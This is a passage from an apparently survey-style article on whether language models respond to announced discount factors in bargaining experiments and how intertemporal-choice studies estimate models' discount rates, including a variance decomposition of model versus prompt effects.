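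The models did finish negotiating somewhat sooner when delay reduced a deal's value more. Negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds on average when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. That is still very slow for such a buyer, because a deal in the third round is worth 16 percent of the same deal in the first.

The developers' strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average and their weakest took 2.75, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was quicker than its GPT-4o-mini. Liang and Xu suggest that capable models use the extra rounds to search for a better contract. When discounting is steep, the delay can lose more value than the better contract adds. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model, and captured 98.7 percent of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8 percent after it, the lowest of the nine. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason for longer before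 each move, it settled sooner, but the split did not change significantly.

### Shares that move too little

The table gives the buyer's average share for each pair of announced discount factors. The last column shows the discount factor we would infer from the deals and the other side's δ alone.

| Announced δ (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share in the experiment | Inferred δ |
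|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% | 0.91 (buyer) |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% | 0.90 (buyer) |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 0.85 (buyer) |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% | 0.77 (seller) |

When the buyer's discount factor rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the seller's falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the buyer's benchmark share rises by 78.3 percentage points. In the experiment, the buyer's actual share rose by 30.7 points, so the models made 39 percent of the benchmark adjustment.

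The models' response was also uneven. When the buyer's discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.7 against a seller with 0.9, her share should fall by half, but on average it fell by only 0.2 points. When her discount factor drops further, from 0.7 to 0.4, her share should fall by 11.9 points, and on average it fell by 11.1. Scaling up every response by the same factor therefore wouldn't correct the error.

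To get the inferred values, we average Rubinstein's formula over who opens, which gives the buyer

(1 − δS)(1 + δB) / (2(1 − δBδS))

where δB is the buyer's discount factor and δS the seller's. Setting this equal to 0.402 with δS = 0.9 gives a δB of 0.85, although the prompt gave 0.4. The corresponding discount rate is 16 percent per round instead of 92 percent, with continuous compounding. The buyer with 0.7 would look just like a buyer with 0.9. An analyst would conclude that these agents were patient, when in fact they had instructions to be impatient and largely failed to act on them.

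Rubinstein's formula ignores the buyer's private information, but this explains little of the error. If we apply the formula to the benchmark shares instead, we get discount factors of 0.73 for the buyer whose true factor is 0.7, 0.48 for the buyer whose true factor is 0.4, and 0.28 for the seller whose true factor is 0.4.

A preference for equal splits could produce the same pattern, and the prompt may have contributed. It included the line "The proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder", which is wrong when the players' discount factors are very unequal. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 gets only about 16 percent of the surplus, even when she proposes. A model that took the line literally may have resisted such an unequal deal because of it. Liang and Xu kept the line even in the prompts without discounting, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

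The theory also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the split. A high-demand buyer has more reason to hide her demand when she is impatient, because she loses more if the seller finds out. Liang and Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning. It judged that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 17.8 percent of their turns when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and in 9.2 percent when the buyer's was 0.4. These labels are approximate, since they are one model's reading of another's text, but the change is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

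Announced patience explains about 14 percent of the variation in the buyer's share in Liang and Xu's study. Patience, the model's capability tier, the level of demand and who opened together explain only 15 percent. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence on the split because it accounts for 90 percent of that explained variation. Their calculation left out which company made the model, which mattered a great deal.

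### Differences between models

Averaged over the four pairs of discount factors, the buyer got 40 percent of the surplus when OpenAI's models bargained with themselves, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The benchmark average is 45 percent in all three cases. The nearly perfect 51.5 percent in the first row of the table therefore averages models that bargain very differently, and is not evidence that any of them solved the game.

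Qwen3-Max can't have responded much to its discount factor as a buyer. Its share of the surplus averaged 91.4 percent across the four pairs of discount factors, so it must have averaged at least 65.6 percent under each pair, even if it took the entire surplus under the other three. When its discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, it should have got 13.1 percent.

In another 1,440 negotiations, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained with each other. The buyer's share ranged from 43 percent when GPT-5.2 bought from Gemini-3-Pro to 79 percent when Gemini-3-Pro bought from Qwen3-Max. The announced discount factors were the same in every pairing, so this 36-point gap came from the choice of models alone. By comparison, moving the buyer from her weakest position to her strongest raised her share by 34.5 points, from 46.1 to 80.6 percent. Someone inferring patience from these deals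 could easily mistake a difference between vendors for a difference in patience.

Results from self-play did not carry over to these pairings either. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept about 9 percent of the surplus against itself, 21 percent against Gemini-3-Pro and 34 percent against GPT-5.2.

Models that wrote about patience did not necessarily bargain according to it. Gemini-3-Pro discussed the two sides' patience directly in its reasoning, and its opening offers claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. But as a buyer it ended up 21.5 points above the benchmark on average, further from it than either of the other models. GPT-5.2, which reasoned more about fair splits and covering costs, was 9.5 points above.

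Some of the weaker models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, although the prompts forbade accepting such deals. This happened in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. A discount factor inferred from these negotiations would partly measure bad arithmetic. The strongest models made no such mistakes in self-play, so their weak response to patience must have another cause.

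### Removing the discount factor and the conversation

When Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. They conclude that the discount factor works mainly as a cue about pace and hardly affects who gets what. The comparison is weak evidence about who gets what, because it used only negotiations in which both sides originally had a discount factor of 0.9. When both sides are equally patient, theory predicts a split close to even on average whatever the discount factor, so removing it should barely change the split. Pairs with unequal discount factors are a better test, and in those the announced numbers did change the split.

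Another 2,160 negotiations used the same discount factors but allowed only numerical offers, not messages. The agreement rate fell slightly, to 96.4 percent, and negotiations took an average of 3.15 rounds. The differences between developers remained, so persuasive language can't be the only cause. Without messages, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent, while the split shifted towards the seller for two of Google's models. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in the split.

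### Choosing an agent's patience

A firm can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, so the agent may bargain as if it were more or less patient than the firm is. In theory, the firm gains by overstating its patience as long as the other side believes the number, because the other side then concedes more. In Liang and Xu's experiment, both prompts presented the discount factor as fact.

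One side's prompt included a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, while the other side's factor stayed at 0.9. Each payoff was then recalculated using the firm's true discount factor. When the true value was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt, but only four did as buyers. The other five earned more as buyers when the prompt understated their patience. The largest gains, after discounting, were $278 per negotiation for GPT-4o-mini and $234 for GPT-5-mini.

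This result is consistent with the table, though not with models bargaining as theory predicts. Lowering the buyer's announced discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 barely reduced her share and shortened the talks by 0.3 rounds. A firm with a true discount factor of 0.9 gains about 3 percent from the shorter talks. Liang and Xu found that some models also benefited from better terms and fewer failed talks.

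When the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt overstated their patience, as theory predicts. As buyers, four did best with the true value, three with a higher one and two with a lower one. These gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. Still, the payoffs differed between settings by more than chance would explain. So a firm that writes its true discount factor into the prompt can't assume that the agent will act on it, or that it is the most profitable number to write.

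### GLEE

The bargaining games in GLEE, by Shapira and colleagues, cover many more combinations of rules. Each player has a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, which makes 16 pairs. The players divide $100, $10,000 or $1 million. The game lasts at most twelve rounds or has a distant end that the players don't know. They may or may not know each other's discount factor, and they may or may not be able to send messages with their offers. These options make 384 versions of the game. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 played about 33,700 games.

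The prompt presents the discount factor as inflation. A player with a δ of 0.9 reads that the money is worth 10 percent less to them with each round, and the software repeats how much has been lost after a rejection. This resembles the shrinking sums in the early laboratory experiments. The model only has to account for the falling value of its money, without adopting a time preference.

One game in the paper shows how little a stated discount factor can matter. Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000, and each round of delay costs Bob 10 percent and Alice nothing. With no limit on rounds, Alice should get everything because she can wait. With ten rounds, Bob makes the last offer, so she should get $410. Alice asked for $900, Bob refused and proposed an even split, and Alice accepted. If Bob had worked backwards from the last round, he could have asked for $656 instead.

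GLEE would be well suited to measuring how strongly models respond to an announced discount factor. In a game with no limit on rounds, a first proposer with a discount factor of 0.95 should get 83 percent against an opponent with 0.8, and 21 percent if the two factors are swapped. Shapira and colleagues included both players' discount factors in their statistical analysis, but they report the effects of information, messages and game length, not of the discount factors. Their data are public, so another researcher could estimate the discount factors' effects.

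They do report indirect evidence that the discount factors matter. They score fairness from 0, when one player takes everything, to 100, when the split is even. Scores were about 3 to 4 points lower when the players knew each other's discount factor, with or without messages and for both lengths of game. This would happen if models demanded more from opponents they knew were losing more by waiting. But the score doesn't show which player got the larger share, so it can't confirm that the more patient player did.

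People also played these games, against Gemini 1.5 Flash. At the end of each bargaining game, Shapira and colleagues asked participants what the inflation rate had been, and excluded the 22.7 percent who got it wrong. It would be worth asking a model a similar question before interpreting its offers, since a model that can't state its discount factor is unlikely to be using it.

### A program that solves the game

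A program can avoid misusing its discount factor by calculating its offers in ordinary code. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* describes such a program, which entered a competition based on GLEE and played against people and other AI agents. The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the messages that accompanied its offers.

When the opponent's discount factor was hidden, the program estimated it from the opponent's demands. It started with ten possible values between 0.5 and 0.99 and, after each demand, gave more weight to the values that would have predicted it. An early version adjusted its estimate too much. In one game, a single demand raised the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92, and the program made a large concession to an opponent who was probably just erratic. The developer, Hayden Arnold, then made each update smaller. Against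 one simulated rational opponent, this reduced the average error after three demands from 0.053 to 0.023.

Better estimates hardly improved the results, however. Arnold ran the program against eleven kinds of simulated opponent, 400 times each, with and without estimating hidden traits. The average bargaining score, where zero means an even split, was 0.238 with estimation and 0.234 without, a difference well within the noise. The type of opponent mattered far more. The program scored 0.467 against a rational opponent and 0.011 against one that never conceded. In live play, its bargaining rating peaked at 1,996, close to the field's median of 2,000.

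Arnold also found that theoretically optimal offers often lost money against real opponents, who did not behave as the theory assumes. In games without a known limit, he therefore kept the program's share between 30 and 70 percent, whatever Rubinstein's formula gave. Liang and Xu's models compressed their splits in much the same way. Some of that compression may have been a sensible response to opponents who would have refused a more extreme offer, rather than a failure to understand the discount factor.

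The same limits would prevent anyone from inferring the program's patience. Against an opponent with a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a first proposer 16 percent if its own δ is 0.4 and 27 percent if it is 0.7. The program would raise both to 30 percent, so its share would be the same with either discount factor in its code.

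## What discount rates do models show when they choose between sooner and later rewards?

In an intertemporal choice task, a researcher offers a model a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, varies the amounts and the delay, and calculates a discount rate from its choices. Unlike a bargaining game, the task has no opponent who might refuse an offer or expect a fair split, which rules out several other explanations for the model's behavior. Yet published rates for language models range from under 4 percent a year to over 200 percent, and researchers disagree about whether models are more or less patient than people.

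### From choices to a rate

Suppose a model can have $100 now or a larger sum in a year. It takes the $100 when the later sum is $140, waits when it is $160, and picks each option about half the time when it is $150. Its indifference point is therefore $150, which implies a discount rate of 50 percent a year.

One indifference point gives the discount for one delay. To get a discount function, the researcher repeats the task at other delays and fits a curve. For a hyperbolic discounter, the later sum that matches $100 now is $100 × (1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is the discount rate, so each day of waiting adds the same amount. If k is 0.001 a day, that amount is 10 cents.

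The 50 percent figure assumes that utility is linear in money, so $150 is worth 1.5 times as much as $100 received on the same day. People usually value each extra dollar a little less than the one before. If utility is the square root of money, $100 gives 10 units and $150 gives 12.25. A model that is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year is then multiplying utility by 10/12.25, or 0.816, for the year's delay, which is a discount rate of 22 percent. More generally, if utility is money raised to the power ρ, the true continuously compounded rate is ρ times the rate calculated by assuming linear utility.

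Researchers can't detect the mistake by collecting more choices between sooner and later rewards. An exponential discounter with square-root utility makes the same choices, at every amount and delay, as one with linear utility and twice the continuous discount rate. Researchers therefore need choices that don't involve delay, and they usually use gambles. Someone with square-root utility would value a 50% chance of $100 the same as $25 for certain, while someone with linear utility would value it at $50.

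The evidence is mixed on whether language models have linear utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) estimated ρ from gambles for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, and found it was close to 1 when the model reasoned before answering. Assuming linear utility therefore looks harmless for that model. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter and no written reasoning, and all twelve were risk-averse.

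Buchanan and Foster estimated attitudes to risk, not discount rates, and their estimates can't be applied directly to choices about delay. They used a quadratic utility function, which eventually turns downwards. For the most risk-averse model, Ministral 3 8B, it peaks at a return of about 44 percent, which implies that the model would prefer a 44 percent return to a 50 percent one. The discount rates below all assume linear utility. Correcting them properly would require estimating risk and time preferences from the same model, with similar sums and prompts.

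### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the first large test, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The larger payment came 1 to 36 months after the first, and the extra tokens amounted to interest of 5 to 200 percent a year. Because neither payment was immediate, present bias should not have affected the answers. The models sometimes replied that they had no preferences, so Goli and Singh wrote a first reply for the model in which it agreed to take part.

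GPT-3.5 waited for the larger payment 22 percent of the time, but it was no more likely to wait at 200 percent interest than at 5 percent. When both payments fell on the same date, it responded to the amounts. It seems to have compared the dates first and the amounts only if the dates were the same. No discount rate describes this rule, so Goli and Singh didn't estimate one. GPT-4 waited only 16 percent of the time, so counting patient choices alone would make GPT-3.5 look more patient.

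GPT-4 chose the later reward more often as the interest rose. Goli and Singh fitted an exponential discount rate and a noise parameter to its choices, and estimated the rate for two groups of languages. In ten languages that can express the future without a special verb form, such as German and Mandarin, the 95 percent confidence interval was 172 to 195 percent a year. In twelve languages that mark the future more strictly, including English, it was 195 to 221 percent.

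Earlier researchers found that speakers of languages in the first group save and plan more, so GPT-4 may have picked up a real difference between groups of people. But the differences among individual languages were much larger than the difference between the two groups. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 percent of the time in Malay and 4.9 percent of the time in Russian. Some of this variation could come from the translations, because GPT had translated the prompts from English.

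GPT-4 became more patient when prompted to think step by step. The intervals for its discount rate fell to 121 to 137 percent in the first group of languages and 130 to 147 percent in the second. Risk and uncertainty came up more often in its written reasons when delays were longer, which suggests that the rate may include doubt about being paid at all. If so, GPT-4's choices would resemble Ana's when she worries that the payer might vanish, rather than those of someone who dislikes waiting.

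Goli and Singh concluded that GPT-4 was much less patient than people. When rewards were in US dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's discount rate in English was 119 percent, while the dollar studies they cite found 4 to 30 percent for people. When rewards were in Danish kroner, the discount rate was 129 percent for GPT-4 and 25 to 28 percent for Danes.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of delays. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years and a smaller sum immediately. They asked each of 217 questions 100 times and, for each delay, looked for the immediate sum at which the model chose each option half the time. They then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these sums.

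Before fitting discount curves, Ross and colleagues checked that each model valued the $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferred some money to none. Only three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All three discounted more steeply than people, but this finding doesn't extend to the other six, which had no sensible discount curve to compare with a human one.

Correcting for the curvature of utility would probably make this difference larger. In separate gambles over gains, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were less risk-averse than people, which suggests that their utility is closer to linear. The correction would therefore lower the human discount rate more than the models' rates.

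### Interest rates for a user

Newer models look far more patient in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which tested sixteen models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and explain its reasoning. The models answered each of 240 offers 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

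Fish and colleagues calculated the choices a perfectly consistent chooser would make at every annual discount rate from 0 to 20 percent, in steps of 0.1. They then assigned each model the rate that best matched its choices. A reliability score measures how close the match is, and a score of 1 means the model always switched between the sooner and later rewards exactly where the rate implies. Scores ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model below 0.80, to 0.98 for GPT-5.

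| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 11.4% | Claude 4.5 Opus: 5.3% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 7.4% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 6.7% | GPT-5: 4.9% |

Of the sixteen models, GPT-5 mini had the lowest discount rate, at 3.8 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest, at 11.4 percent. Models have not steadily become more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate is about twice the 5.4 percent of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search for each model's rate stopped at 20 percent, so it would have understated the rate of a model as impatient as GPT-4 in 2023. None of the sixteen came near that limit, so it probably didn't distort their rates much.

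Fish and colleagues also checked whether the models could apply a given discount rate. They added a sentence saying the user wanted choices consistent with a particular annual rate, from 1 to 20 percent, and offered sums just above and below the correct cut-off. At 10 percent, for example, $100 now is worth as much as $110.52 in a year, so the later sums were $109, $110, $111 and $112. The fifteen models that took this test chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time.

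GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, which also took part in Liang and Xu's bargaining experiment, both scored 100 percent, after rounding, on the stated-rate check. They can evidently discount a sum when the rate is in the prompt. Working out what an opponent who also discounts will accept is probably harder, which would help explain the weak response to announced discount factors in the bargaining experiment.

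The low rates may reflect the models' assumptions about financial markets rather than time preferences. A return of 4 to 11 percent is roughly what people expect from savings or shares, and a model choosing for a user might compare the offer with what $100 could earn elsewhere. Advice based on that comparison would be sound for a user who can borrow and lend at the market rate, however patient they are. In Goli and Singh's study, GPT-4 often discussed other investments when explaining its choices.

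### A questionnaire made for people

The Kirby questionnaire, a standard psychological test, has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. One offers $31 today or $85 in a week. A hyperbolic discounter takes the $31 only if their discount rate, k, is above 0.25 a day. Each question has a different cut-off, and the person's k is the value that fits the most answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to several models and estimated k at 0.0025 a day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of the larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The human figure, 0.013, came from the comparison group in a study of heroin users, so the models appeared to discount five to eight times less steeply than people. The three identical values are probably due to the coarse estimates that 27 questions allow, not to the models having exactly the same discount rate.

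Kirby's heroin users had a discount rate k of 0.025, about twice that of the comparison group. Prompting the two Qwen models to play a heroin user raised their k by a factor of about 1.6, to 0.0041 and 0.0025. The models reproduced much of the relative difference between the groups, but both simulated heroin users still looked more patient than Kirby's comparison group.

The apparent patience disappeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later reward in each of the 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate reward, to find the exact amount at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 questions, and its median k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire estimate and higher than the human figure. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

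These medians leave out questions on which the model never changed its answer, and its choices there can be extremely impatient or extremely patient. When asked to reason first, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week. At a lower offer, its reasons included inflation. Choosing the $31 implies a k above 2.7 a day, at which $100 in a year would be worth about 10 cents today. Qwen3-8B, reasoning as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, saying that waiting "might help with impulse control".

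Tak and colleagues found a different problem in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. They fitted the probability of waiting as

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)))

where d is the delay, r is the percentage by which the later reward is larger, and the three b's are constants estimated from the choices. Setting the probability to one half gives the premium the model requires at each delay. For a hyperbolic discounter whose earlier reward is immediate, that premium is kd, a rising straight line. Qwen3-4B's line sloped down, so it required less compensation for a longer wait.

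Qwen3-8B required more compensation for longer waits, as theory predicts, though it discounted only weakly at short delays. By contrast, no ordinary discount function fits the answers of someone who asks for an extra $20 to wait a month but only $10 to wait a year. A researcher who tested only the one-month delay would still calculate a discount rate, which would suggest strong impatience.

Qwen3-4B therefore looks more patient than people under one method, less patient under another, and under the third it doesn't seem to discount in the ordinary sense. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the prompts and the amount of reasoning differed. But we can't treat 0.0025 as the model's discount rate just because 89 percent of its questionnaire answers were consistent with that value.

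### The results on one scale

To compare the studies, we convert each rate into today's value of $100 received in a year. We compound the yearly rates from Fish and colleagues continuously, as they do in their stated-rate check, and the other yearly rates annually.

| Who chose | Source | Reported rate | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tokens, answer only | Goli and Singh | 172–221% a year | $31–37 |
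| GPT-4, tokens, reasoning first | Goli and Singh | 121–147% a year | $40–45 |
| GPT-4, US dollars, answer only | Goli and Singh | 119% a year | $46 |
| Sixteen models, choosing for a user | Fish and colleagues | 3.8–11.4% a year | $89–96 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0016 a day | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0025 a day | $52 |
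| Qwen3-4B, search for the switching amount | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | median k = 0.018 a day | $13 |
| Qwen3-8B, search for the switching amount | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | median k = 0.057 a day | $5 |
| People, US dollars | cited by Goli and Singh | 4–30% a year | $77–96 |
| People, Danish kroner | cited by Goli and Singh | 25–28% a year | $78–80 |
| People, questionnaire | cited by Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.013 a day | $17 |

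The last column compares sums of money, not utility, so curved utility wouldn't change those amounts, but it would change how much of the gap between $100 and the value today we can attribute to time preference.

The values based on the questionnaire are also extrapolations, since its longest delay is about six months, and they depend heavily on the assumed curve. On a hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.013, $100 in thirty days is worth $72 today, and $100 in a year is worth $17. An exponential curve with the same thirty-day value would make $100 in a year worth about $2.

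Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it an open question which discount curve fits language models. Fish and colleagues cite *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) as suggesting that models may discount hyperbolically, but they report a single interest rate for each model in their own headline figures.

### Are models more patient than people?

Much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with people who value $100 in a year at $77 to $96 today, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared their models with a questionnaire group who value it at $17. If we swap the benchmarks, both conclusions reverse, so that GPT-4 looks more patient than the questionnaire group and Qwen3-8B looks less patient than the Danes in Goli and Singh's benchmark.

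The reversal also appears at thirty days, so it doesn't depend on extrapolating to a year. $100 received in thirty days is worth about $91 today to GPT-4 when it chooses between tokens, compared with $72 to the questionnaire group. The same $100 is worth $95 to Qwen3-8B on the questionnaire, compared with $98 to the Danes.

The human benchmarks differ so much partly because the tasks differ. The questionnaire offers small sums after short delays, and people usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones. A fair comparison would have models and people choose between the same payoffs at the same delays, and fit the same curve to both sets of choices. Even then, the people might receive the money, while the model's choices would be hypothetical.

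The human benchmark can't explain the differences between models. GPT-4's discount rate for dollars was 119 percent in 2023, while the later GPT-4o's was 6.7 percent. The tests also differed, because GPT-4 played a survey participant who answered without explanation, whereas GPT-4o chose for a user and gave reasons. Asking for reasons made GPT-4 more patient in its token choices, but not nearly enough to account for the gap. The rest could come from the newer model, the role, or both. Running GPT-4o with Goli and Singh's prompt would help separate these two effects.

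Reasoning doesn't always increase patience. It made GPT-4 more patient, but it made Qwen3-4B choose immediate money on more than half of the questions, even when the later reward was 20 times as large. Rewording the question can also change a model's discount rate. So these studies can't yet confirm or refute the claim that models are more patient than people. At most, they show that recent large models, when choosing for a user, usually accept a return in the range of ordinary investments.

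### Rates per year and factors per round

Fish and colleagues suggest that their results broadly confirm the idea, from Deng and colleagues' bargaining study, that language models have some kind of internal discount factor. Their reliability scores support the weaker claim that many models choose consistently between sums paid at different times, but not the discount factors that Deng and colleagues inferred from bargaining.

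Those factors were 0.59 per round for agents told to be patient and 0.28 for busy ones. At GPT-5's rate of 4.9 percent a year, a round would have to last almost 11 years to produce a factor of 0.59, and 26 years to produce 0.28. If a round lasted a day, GPT-5's factor would be 0.99987. The bargaining study used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an older model from a different developer, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

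The yearly discount rate and the per-round discount factor have different units and come from different evidence. The yearly rate comes from choices between specified amounts on specified dates, while the per-round factor also depends on the assumption that both bargainers play Rubinstein's equilibrium.

To compare bargaining and choice tasks properly, a researcher would have to give one model both. Each refusal in the bargaining game could delay payment by a month, as it did for some of the students in Irvine. In the choice task, the model could choose between the same sums a month apart. If the model requires at least $105 next month to give up $100 now, its monthly discount factor is about 0.95, assuming linear utility. The researcher could then use Rubinstein's formula to predict how the model should bargain against an opponent whose discount factor it knows, after allowing for any risk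 that talks will break down.

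## How are prompt and context effects separated from a stable preference?

Comparing a model's bargaining with its choices between sooner and later rewards makes sense only if the model has a reasonably stable discount rate. Two methods gave very different rates for Qwen3-4B. One of the methods may be poor, or the model may have no stable rate. To check, researchers can change parts of the question that shouldn't matter and see how much the estimated rate changes.

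### A definition that can fail

A model's time preference is stable if its discount rate stays similar when a researcher rewords or repeats the question, swaps the options, multiplies both sums by the same factor, changes the currency, or asks about a user's choice instead of the model's own. Models should also keep their ranking from most to least patient. This is a separate test, because a new wording that doubled every model's discount rate would leave the ranking unchanged.

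The researcher should set a threshold for "similar" before collecting data. For example, she could require each rate to stay within a quarter of its average. This threshold is arbitrary, but a model can fail to meet it. She should also require the model's choices to respond to the amounts and the delay. Otherwise a model that always picked the later reward would count as perfectly stable, though it would have no measurable rate.

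Some changes to a prompt alter the question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes that prompts measure the same thing only if they share a task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, a paraphrased prompt measures the same preference again, but adding an instruction to think step by step creates a separate condition. Changing the currency or role is a borderline case, since a model might reasonably ask for more interest in a currency with high inflation.

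### Splitting the variance

To measure stability, a researcher gives every model every prompt (a factorial design) and repeats each combination many times. Each run has to be a full set of choices between sooner and later rewards, because one choice isn't enough to estimate a discount factor. She then treats each estimate of δ as a sum:

δ = overall average + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + run

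The model term measures how much more or less patient a model is than average across all prompts. The prompt term measures how much a wording shifts all the models' patience together, and the model-by-prompt term measures how much that shift differs for a particular model. The run term measures the variation among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt.

With only one run per combination, the researcher would mistake some of the run-to-run variation for an effect of wording. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to wording, treats its estimate of the prompt's share of the variation as an upper bound. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. Messing points out that the model then always picks the most likely next word, which hides how close the alternatives were in probability.

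Here is an invented example with three models and three prompts. Each entry is the average yearly δ from ten runs.

| Invented data | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Suppose the variance between runs of the same model and prompt is 0.0020, a standard deviation of about 0.045. To find the model-by-prompt variance, we first calculate what each entry would be if the model and prompt effects added up. Model A under prompt 2 would be 0.88 + 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.88, but the table has 0.92, a difference of 0.04. Squaring all nine differences, adding them and dividing by four (the degrees of freedom) gives 0.0018. Of this, 0.0020/10 = 0.0002 is noise from averaging ten runs, so the model-by-prompt variance is 0.0016.

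The variance of the three model averages is 0.0064. Each average covers only three prompts, so we subtract 0.0018/3 and get 0.0058. The same correction reduces the variance of the prompt averages from 0.0009 to 0.0003.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0058 | 60% |
| Prompt | 0.0003 | 3% |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.0016 | 16% |
| Run | 0.0020 | 21% |

Differences between models account for 60 percent of the variance, and the models rank in the same order under all three prompts. But Model A's discount rate is 8 percent a year under prompt 2 and 19 percent under prompt 3, so it fails the requirement to stay within a quarter of its average. If one team tested Model A with prompt 3 and another tested Model B with prompt 1, comparing their results would wrongly suggest that Model B is more patient.

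The 60 percent also depends on which models are in the table. Adding a very impatient fourth model would raise the share due to the model without making any model more stable. Researchers should report how much each model's rate varies as well as the overall split. They also need many more than three models to estimate the split reliably.

When the number of runs is limited, spreading them over many prompts gives a more precise estimate of a model's average δ than repeating one prompt. With these variances, ten runs of one prompt would give a typical error of 0.046, and a thousand runs would only reduce it to 0.044. Ten runs spread over ten prompts would reduce it to 0.020. Messing found that in two applications, rating safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than they should have been because they ignored the choice of prompt and model.

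### How stable are other measured traits?

No one appears to have published how much of the variance in AI agents' discount factors comes from the model and how much from the prompt, and results for other traits vary widely. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of model explained 41 percent of the variance in originality and the prompt 36 percent. For fluency, the model explained 51 percent and the prompt 4 percent.

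Results from surveys of values are less encouraging. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from international surveys, using thirty wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across runs to the standard deviation across wordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. The problem wasn't limited to small models, since GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

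Nguyen and Ahmad's test is deliberately strict. Model A in the invented table would fail it with a ratio of 1.13, even though the model accounts for most of the variance. If we combined the two sources of noise by adding their variances instead, the ratio would be 0.80 and Model A would pass.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. Each model's top destinations stabilised within a few runs, and switching models usually changed the answers more than changing the prompt did. But the difference between the two largest Llama models was about as large as the effect of changing the traveller's age. Prompts could therefore matter as much as the choice of model when the models are similar, and the leading models may have similar discount rates.

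### Telling a model to be patient

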